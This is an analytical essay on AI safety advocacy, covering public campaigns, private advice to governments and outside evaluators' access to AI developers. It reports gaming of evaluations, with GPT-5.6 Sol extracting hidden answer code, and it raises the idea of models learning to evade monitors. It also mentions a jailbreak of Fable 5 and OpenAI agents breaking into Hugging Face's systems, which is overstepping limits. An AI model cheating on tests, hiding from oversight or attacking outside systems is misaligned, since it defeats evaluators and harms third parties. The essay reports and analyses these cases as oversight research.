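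| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Supporters per month | Staff on parliamentary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | about 3 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 5.8 | about 3 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

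At Westminster alone, ControlAI was slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. However, its subject was much less familiar, and its request was harder than that of the Big Ask, whose supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion. The Big Ask also ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's campaign has not produced a law.

Others can hold a legislator to a public signature but not to a private assurance. García Martínez advises giving every party the same message, because they will compare what they heard.

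Supporters soon went further than the statement. In January 2026, a member of the Lords asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By then, ControlAI was expanding abroad. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and credits its work with leading to a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament.

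On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of the British supporters, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. Bills that individual members introduce without government support very rarely become law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government declined to support the bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government also rejected the emergency shutdown power.

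On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could outrun human control and that he wanted a G20 agreement on it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) describes this as the main goal of Britain's presidency. The lawmakers had asked for much the same thing eleven weeks earlier, but Burnham's principles do not include a ban. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists human control, transparency and independent verification among them. His main evidence was a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, and he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The campaign may have made it safer for him to raise the subject, but his case for doing so came from a trusted body inside government.

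### Does public pressure open doors for insiders?

When Charbel-Raphael credited insiders with many turning points in AI governance, a colleague replied that outside pressure may have made their success possible. He partly agreed, but added that someone still had to use the opportunity. Sociologists call the general idea a "radical flank effect", in which a radical group changes how people treat the moderates in its movement, which can help or hurt the moderates.

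The early evidence was historical. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines traced donations to American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that moderate groups received more outside money as other parts of the movement became more radical. His data cannot rule out other causes, because public opinion and the law were changing at the same time.

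*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about a moderate group alongside another group that was either radical or not. When the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction, participants supported the moderates more because they looked less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics had no such effect.

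*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This is a correlation, and people who follow the news closely may have changed their views for other reasons.

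Other research found that radical tactics did harm. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movement that used them. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) compared mass nonviolent campaigns across the twentieth century. Campaigns tended to have lower participation when an armed group was fighting for the same cause, and lower participation made success less likely.

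Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. A protest can make the public like the radicals less and the moderates more, so the findings of *The Activist's Dilemma* and the 2022 experiments are compatible. Findings about violence also don't necessarily apply to blocking a road.

For AI, the most important disagreement is over whether radical demands help moderates. ControlAI and its allies have a radical demand but use conventional methods, and the 2022 experiments suggest that this will do little for moderates. Schifeling and Hoffman's analysis of American news coverage, *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), suggests that radical demands can help. After McKibben's campaign for universities to sell their fossil-fuel shares entered the debate, milder ideas such as a carbon tax got more attention and legitimacy, while the campaign's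 own demand made little progress.

The British government's response to Sobel's bill resembles that result. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers rejected the ban but were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Ministers may have been considering that action anyway. None of these researchers measured whether officials became more willing to meet moderate advisers, so the claim that outsiders help insiders get access to officials is plausible but untested.

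### Setting a deadline for going public

Recipients can ignore a private request for years if doing so has no consequences. Computer security researchers faced this problem when they reported flaws to software companies. Publishing a flaw immediately helped attackers, but keeping it private gave companies little reason to fix it quickly. The researchers' usual solution is to report the flaw privately and tell the company when they will publish the details.

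Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software made by Google and other companies, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. The team can add 14 days to the deadline when a fix is nearly ready, but allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which company and product are affected and when the deadline expires. Outsiders then know that a private exchange is under way without learning anything that would help attackers.

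Publicly disclosing software vulnerabilities seems to make companies fix them sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Before the first meeting, an AI safety organisation should say in writing which information it will keep confidential and that it remains free to publish its own opinions. Its request should be something outsiders can check, such as publishing a test report by 1 March, because nobody can tell whether a company has met a request to "take safety more seriously". The organisation should also say what it will publish if the request is not met by the deadline, and what would justify an extension. It has to settle all this before signing a non-disclosure agreement, because the agreement may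 make the deadline impossible to enforce.

The target will ask itself whether the threat is real. Let P be what the organisation gains from publicity, R the value of being known to keep its deadlines, and A the value of the access it would lose. It has reason to carry out the threat only if

P + R > A

Suppose P is 2 and A is 5. If the organisation deals with only one company and R is 1, it will back down, and the company can probably work that out. If it deals with twenty companies that all watch what it does, R might be 4, which makes the threat credible. Project Zero is in a strong position because it reports to many companies and needs nobody's permission to examine their software. An evaluator that depends on one developer for access has a weaker position and should be slow to announce a deadline it would be unwilling to enforce.

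Going public can damage more than the one relationship. Other companies may become more guarded, and officials who dislike surprises may stop calling. The organisation can also use the threat only once per issue, since after publication it has nothing left to withhold. If it extends a deadline without a good reason, the next target will expect an extension too.

### The 2025 letter about Google's safety pledge

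Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what outsiders can do when a company has made a public promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, to be open about how they did so, and to explain what part governments and other outside bodies played in the testing.

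Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It published a short document about the model 22 days later and a fuller one in late April. In June, the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 29 August, *TIME* reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. They wanted Google to publish safety reports on a clear timetable, define "deployment" in the ordinary sense of public availability, and say which outside bodies had tested its models. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

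The case for going public was strong. The pledge was published, so the lawmakers could quote it and readers could compare it with the dates. Google has customers and a reputation to protect. PauseAI also had little private access to lose. The weak point was the wording, since the accusation depended partly on whether an experimental public release counts as deployment.

The letter was less well timed. By the end of August the missing documents had been public for four months, so it could only influence future releases. A campaigner could have written to Google in the first week, asked for the report within 30 days and gone public on 24 April if it had not appeared. That would have put pressure on the company while users still had only the short document.

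The letter's effect is hard to judge. Google had announced in July that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to send safety reports on their most capable models to EU regulators. Better reporting after August could be due to the letter, the code or both.

### Signs of a wrong choice

Organisations sometimes bring the caution of private advocacy into public campaigns. CeSIA once declined to co-sign a submission that about ten civil society organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but the text named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading. That caution might suit a first private meeting, but in a public document it gives up the freedom to speak plainly without gaining private trust.

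The opposite mistake is to lecture the one official who matters. Charbel-Raphael uses the term "the bazooka" for delivering prepared points regardless of what the listener needs. This can work on legislators because there are always others to try, but an adviser in a small ministerial office may stop answering emails and tell colleagues why.

Organisations can also approach the wrong people through the right channel. Charbel-Raphael observes that legislators who are free to sign statements often have little power to act, while people with power generally cannot sign. Asking a minister's adviser for a signature puts her in an impossible position. Asking a backbencher to change government policy single-handedly invites the reply that García Martínez got halfway through one briefing, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up the next step much earlier, such as a parliamentary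 question, a speech or an amendment.

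## Advising government officials in private

Organisations that advise governments in private try to influence the wording of documents that ministers will sign. A minister's adviser can change that wording, even though she can rarely sign a campaign statement. Charbel-Raphael has published an unusually detailed account of this work, drawn from CeSIA's dealings with ministries in Paris and with international bodies. He says that 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is invisible, and guesses that the figure for policy work inside administrations is nearer 90 per cent. Outsiders cannot check either figure.

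Charbel-Raphael describes three stances an adviser can take in a meeting. The "bazooka" delivers a prepared lecture. The "useful assistant" listens first and helps with whatever the official is working on that month. The "trusted advisor" is someone the official calls without prompting. Charbel-Raphael started with the bazooka and now spends a growing part of his time on the other two. In his account, an adviser earns trust by being useful, and can eventually use that trust to raise the risks he came to talk about.

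### Finding the person who decides

It helps to start from a specific decision and ask who drafts the text, who signs it and who can stop it. According to Charbel-Raphael, the French president's office sets the long-term direction, such as the topic of an international summit. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does, what France puts on the G7's agenda and whether France supports changes to the EU's AI rules.

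An adviser in Washington can easily brief the wrong person. In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, persuaded President Trump to scrap a planned order on reviewing AI models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that he did so in a last-minute call, after a White House team had spent months negotiating the text. The call would have undone the work of an adviser who had briefed only that team.

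The following month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used his powers over exports to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Charbel-Raphael bets that his readers did not know about Lutnick before then. An adviser therefore needs to know the people who can block a decision and the departments whose general powers cover AI.

### The first meeting and the memo

The senior officials Charbel-Raphael deals with in continental Europe do not treat Twitter as a serious source. He finds that emails, direct messages and spoken briefings work best. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn page and found that most likes came from people already in its community. Published work still helps an organisation get a first meeting, because an official who gets an email from a stranger will probably look the stranger up. He recommends producing only enough prestigious work to earn standing.

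In the meeting, a useful adviser finds out what the official has to produce and by when. Afterwards he sends a short note on a question she is stuck on, or introduces her to someone who can answer it. The question may have little to do with catastrophic risk, his main concern, but weeks or months later she may call with one that is closer to it.

An organisation can show in a memo that a measure is politically safe by citing an opinion poll or an official document that already uses the same wording. CeSIA, for example, tells political advisers about its OpinionWay poll, in which French respondents supported "red lines" for AI (limits that nobody may cross) by nine to one.

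Suppose that an official has to send comments on a draft G7 text by Thursday. She will not have time for a fifty-page report on loss of control. She can use a single page that contains:

- the paragraph to change and the replacement wording
- an earlier official document that already accepts the idea
- the objection that another government is most likely to raise, with an answer
- the reason the change matters.

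The reason for a clause is easy to leave out, but an official who does not know it cannot defend the clause when a company or another government asks her to delete it.

Charbel-Raphael says that CeSIA changed the text of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The framework, run by the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a list of questions that AI companies answer publicly. CeSIA says that it got questions added on whistleblower protection and on when a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the company reduces it.

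The other is a report on red lines by a working group at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The draft set limits on how people may use AI but none on how AI systems may behave, and it barely covered loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on behaviour, which it says the group accepted. The report had not come out when Charbel-Raphael described this in July 2026.

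These claims are easier to check than a claim to have changed a minister's mind, because anyone can look for the questions and the section in the published documents. The documents do not show who proposed the questions or the section, or whether other organisations had asked for the same thing. Neither document forces a company to do anything safer. Charbel-Raphael also lists larger turning points in AI governance, and says that CeSIA was absent from the vast majority of them.

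### Bringing in a scientist, then speaking plainly

An adviser who needs to be invited back can have someone else deliver the alarming part of the message. At AI Safety Connect's side events, policymakers listened to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of doom at 99.99999 per cent. Charbel-Raphael reports that some of them were shaken, but not what they did afterwards.

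Few researchers would defend Yampolskiy's estimate, and an official who later learns this may lose some trust in the adviser who invited him. It is safer to invite a scientist whose estimate the adviser roughly shares, and to tell the official beforehand where adviser and scientist disagree.

The adviser eventually has to state his own views as well. Charbel-Raphael accepts this but does not say when, and the next meeting will always seem like a better time. One solution is to decide at the start to raise the main worry with the official by, say, the third meeting.

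Waiting to bring up extinction risk also raises a question of honesty. An official who has accepted months of help with cybersecurity may feel used when she learns that her helper came to talk about human extinction. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a government's other goals. But she insists that the benefit to those other goals be genuine, and warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences. An adviser can name his employer, funder and main concern in the first email and still spend the meeting on the official's problem.

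### Rishi Sunak's advisers and the Bletchley summit

The best-known British case of private influence on AI policy unfolded over about six months in 2023. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed AI with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at Downing Street, as *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) recounts. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI, and his government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Matt Clifford, another investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, prepared the summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

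Critics objected to the advisers, the guest list and the subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that fears of extinction often drew attention away from the harm that companies were already doing. It cites a Politico article by Laurie Clarke with a headline about "Silicon Valley Doomers" shaping Sunak's plans. Spiked (2023), a British opinion magazine, went much further, declaring that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It claimed that money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, had bought respectability for fringe beliefs. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

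Defenders can reply that much of this influence was public. Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", so his views were known before the government appointed him. Hundreds of scientists and executives had also signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI before Sunak announced the summit, as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) points out. Sunak could therefore have learned about the risk without secret advice.

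They can also point to the outcome of the UK AI Safety Summit. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) credits British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough". In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, published a week before the event, Gill noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a focus on doom. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, he counted the attendance of the US vice president, the president of the European Commission and China among the summit's successes, though he thought the deference to technology companies would have looked strange to an outsider.

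The critics do not offer enough evidence for the charge of capture. Donations to think tanks do not show that Sunak would have acted differently without them. The complaint about narrowness is stronger, and it holds even if the advisers were right about the risk. If an investor, a company head and a researcher read the same papers and attend the same events, a prime minister who hears the same warning from all three may mistake something closer to one opinion for three independent ones.

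### Fellows and RAND staff in Washington

In the United States, the dispute was about people who worked inside government while an outside organisation paid them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a nonprofit can pay the salary of a fellow in a federal agency or on Capitol Hill. The Horizon Institute for Public Service used money from Open Philanthropy to place fellows with expertise in AI. Their hosts got skilled staff for free. Because the fellows worked alongside colleagues who drafted policy, they did not need to secure a first meeting or wait for an official to call.

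*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's October 2023 findings that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators Chuck Schumer relied on while leading the Senate's work on AI rules each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

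A second set of reports concerned RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major White House action due the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny had sat on Horizon's advisory board.

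Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI industry, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Other critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

After a later attack by Sacks, a spokesperson defended Open Philanthropy in general terms, telling Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. The placements were nonpartisan in the sense that two of the four senators were Democrats and two were Republicans. The practice was legal, and the sums were modest by Washington standards. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying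 in 2022. Congress has few technical staff, so an office that turned down a fellow might have relied on those companies' lobbyists instead.

The reporting shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it does not identify any clause that a fellow put into a bill against the wishes of the office. Matheny's remark is good evidence that RAND contributed to the White House's work, but weak evidence of how much that contribution mattered, because a leader speaking to his own staff has a reason to make their work sound important.

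Still, there is a conflict of interest even without proof of a bad clause. A fellow who expects to return to a small field with one dominant funder has a reason not to offend that funder, even if it never gives instructions. Offices could reduce the problem by publicly naming each fellow's funder and keeping fellows away from matters in which that funder has a direct stake. The second rule would be hard to apply to a foundation that wants to influence AI policy in general.

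### How access fails

Private access often ends when a government loses power, as Charbel-Raphael concedes, and the policies shaped through that access may end too. Sunak lost office in July 2024, eight months after Bletchley. In January 2025 his Labour successors published a plan that presented AI as critical to economic growth. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) describe the new government's language on AI as a mix of "bullish and deferential". Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to office, also in January 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, 2026), so whatever RAND had contributed to the order lasted less than 15 months.

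Sunak's taskforce outlasted his government. It became the AI Safety Institute, which Labour renamed the AI Security Institute, and Andy Burnham was still relying on its advice in November 2026. A president can cancel an order with a signature, but closing an institute means dismissing experts whom a new government may find useful. Whittlestone argues that a government that can monitor AI capabilities can use that knowledge to spot technology trends and foreign threats, whether or not it cares about AI safety. Advisers who expect a change of government should therefore prefer institutions that serve several purposes, and should get to know career officials as well as political appointees.

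Private advice also favours requests that are already acceptable. One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations in ways that change policy. In an invented example, an adviser can push for one of two policies. A reporting rule has a 50 per cent chance of adoption and would reduce risk by 1 unit. A strict limit on training has a 5 per cent chance and would reduce risk by 20 units. The expected reduction is 0.5 units for the reporting rule (0.5 × 1) and 1 unit for the limit (0.05 × 20). But an adviser who counts citations will choose the reporting rule, because it is ten times as likely to produce one. Winning the reporting rule may also build trust that makes the limit possible later, but citation counts don't measure that either.

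Advisers may also be tempted to soften their message. An adviser who believes that AI could kill everyone may write "severe risks" in a memo. The official shortens this to "risks", and the minister says "challenges" in a speech. Each edit is small and sensible, but together they remove the warning. The adviser can see the bad effects of being blunt, such as an unanswered email, but he cannot see what the official would have done if she had understood him.

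Outsiders don't read private memos to officials, so they can't correct errors in them. Critics may challenge a wrong figure in a published paper within days, while the same figure in a private memo can reach a minister's speech unchallenged. A simple precaution is to show each memo to an expert who has no relationship with the official to protect, and ask what is wrong or missing.

### Who had access in Washington after Mythos

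American policy in 2025 and 2026 made it harder to advise officials privately about AI safety. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, the successor to Bletchley, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to capture regulators through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere, but this did not help anyone who wanted to raise catastrophic risk with the White House, because a private memo will not persuade officials who regard the subject as a commercial trick.

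Anthropic's Mythos model changed officials' minds within a few weeks, at least about cyberattacks. After a White House briefing on what such models could do, JD Vance held a call in April 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. Mint's *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that he was alarmed about the danger to small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. The White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of its response. Also in April, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met privately with the heads of several large banks, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. White House staff then briefed the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an order to review new models.

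Sacks stopped this order in May, but Trump signed an order on 2 June. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) describes its central provision, under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

A week later a private conversation had a much larger effect. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round the safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic.

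On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told officials. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up during a scheduled call about something else, and that the officials sent him to Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The accounts therefore differ on whether Amazon used its access to raise an alarm or the government sought its advice.

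The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Lutnick then banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Sacks wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Its technical staff met officials almost daily in the first few days. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after what IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* calls "behind-the-scenes negotiations".

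The episode supports the insiders' belief that a few conversations can decide policy. Within a day, Jassy's conversations had an effect that years of public warnings had not. But the episode also shows how badly a closed process can work. Outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak was serious, and Amazon refused to discuss what it had told the government. If the government had indeed approved the release in private, its approval protected Anthropic for only three days. In The Standard's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*, the export-control expert Jimmy Goodrich complains that the ban even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

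None of these reports names an AI safety organisation among the people whom officials consulted. Some organisations may have given advice without journalists finding out, and Charbel-Raphael includes "Who briefed the American administration after Mythos?" among his questions about invisible work. On the public record, though, officials gave access to people who ran the models, the cloud services and the banks, and who had information or cooperation that officials needed that week. A safety group usually has neither, unless it has tested the model itself or already has a usable proposal. Whittlestone had recommended preparing such proposals while interest was low, so that they would be ready when an incident raised it.

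The process has not become much more open since. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new review process were confidential. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with AI companies in late September, and Vance praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them. Charbel-Raphael thinks anyone who can get into the White House should make advising it a priority. If the United States refuses to engage through the end of 2028, he expects that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait.

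## Advising frontier AI developers in private

An organisation that wants to know how an unreleased AI model behaves usually has to ask the company that built it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are expected to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but it is unclear what that means in practice. Outsiders' access therefore depends mostly on what each developer agrees to. The table lists the usual arrangements, from loosest to tightest.

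| Arrangement | What the organisation sees | What it may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a company leader | what the leader chooses to say | by custom, nothing that identifies the speaker | either side |
| Confidential comments on a safety policy | a draft, sometimes with supporting data | its general views, but not the draft | either side |
| Board seat | internal plans and finances | very little, because directors have to keep the company's secrets | the director, or whoever has the power to remove directors |
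| Testing or investigation under a non-disclosure agreement | the models, records and staff that the company agrees to provide | what the contract allows, often after the company has reviewed it | usually the company, by withdrawing access |

A conversation leaves no document, so an adviser cannot later show what the leader said. When an adviser comments on a draft policy, the developer can fix weak passages before committing to them publicly, and the adviser can compare the draft with the final version. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because they never saw the draft or the comments. METR avoided this problem in one case. After reviewing how OpenAI had tested the risks of its model gpt-oss, it published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, which it lists among its *Updates*.

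### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work with another director, and visit OpenAI about once a week.

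A director can see and vote on plans that no outside tester sees. But when OpenAI listed its board about a year later, the other three members were all co-founders, so they could outvote him. He also could not share what he learned with the rest of the field.

Karnofsky had close personal ties to the people he was to oversee. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and said that OpenAI staff had reviewed its account of the grant before publication. Such ties make it easier for an organisation to gain access to a developer, but harder to show that it is independent.

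In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the main thing OpenAI got from the grant was Open Philanthropy's endorsement, since the money did not seem to matter much to OpenAI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Other critics thought the money did matter, because it helped OpenAI advance AI faster. Defenders reply that OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere and that organisations often offer large early backers a board seat.

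Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and outsiders still have little evidence either way. Supporters say he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but they do not name a decision that he changed. According to a second-hand account, the seat did lead to improvements, but a non-disclosure agreement prevents the people involved from describing them, so the best evidence in the grant's favour may be confidential.

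### What METR has agreed to

METR has disclosed more about its terms than most organisations that work with developers. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its first tests, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The results were not formally expected to affect whether a model was released. METR therefore asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

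By 2025 METR was publishing reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve them first. METR stated this at the top of its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After an earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected the conclusions, though readers cannot check that claim.

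In February and March 2026, METR tried better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public report. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped negotiate the agreements, puts the public report at over 300 pages.

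The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it. They could, however, redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Each company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, and a rule like this can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and three have a serious fault in their monitoring. If two of those three leave before publication, the report will cover eight companies, only one of which has the fault, and readers will see a rate of 12.5 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent. Readers of METR's report cannot tell whether any other company joined and then left.

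METR admits that needing good relations with companies affected how it designed the pilot and how strongly it opposed redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer therefore cannot threaten its budget, but can still refuse it access to the next model.

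The better terms did not apply when METR (2026) evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement that again required OpenAI's approval. It had a private, informal understanding, which it could not have enforced, that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and trade secrets. METR says that it changed no conclusions and softened no language because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

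### What a tester can verify

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also shows that evaluators with access to a model can still be very unsure of its capabilities. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

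METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. So on the most important question, METR relied partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

Outsiders find it even harder to test whether the company can control its models. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving and reported the incidents. If a later model is caught misbehaving less often, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says an evaluator cannot tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. When METR reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic, it likewise had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith.

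### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had recently discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

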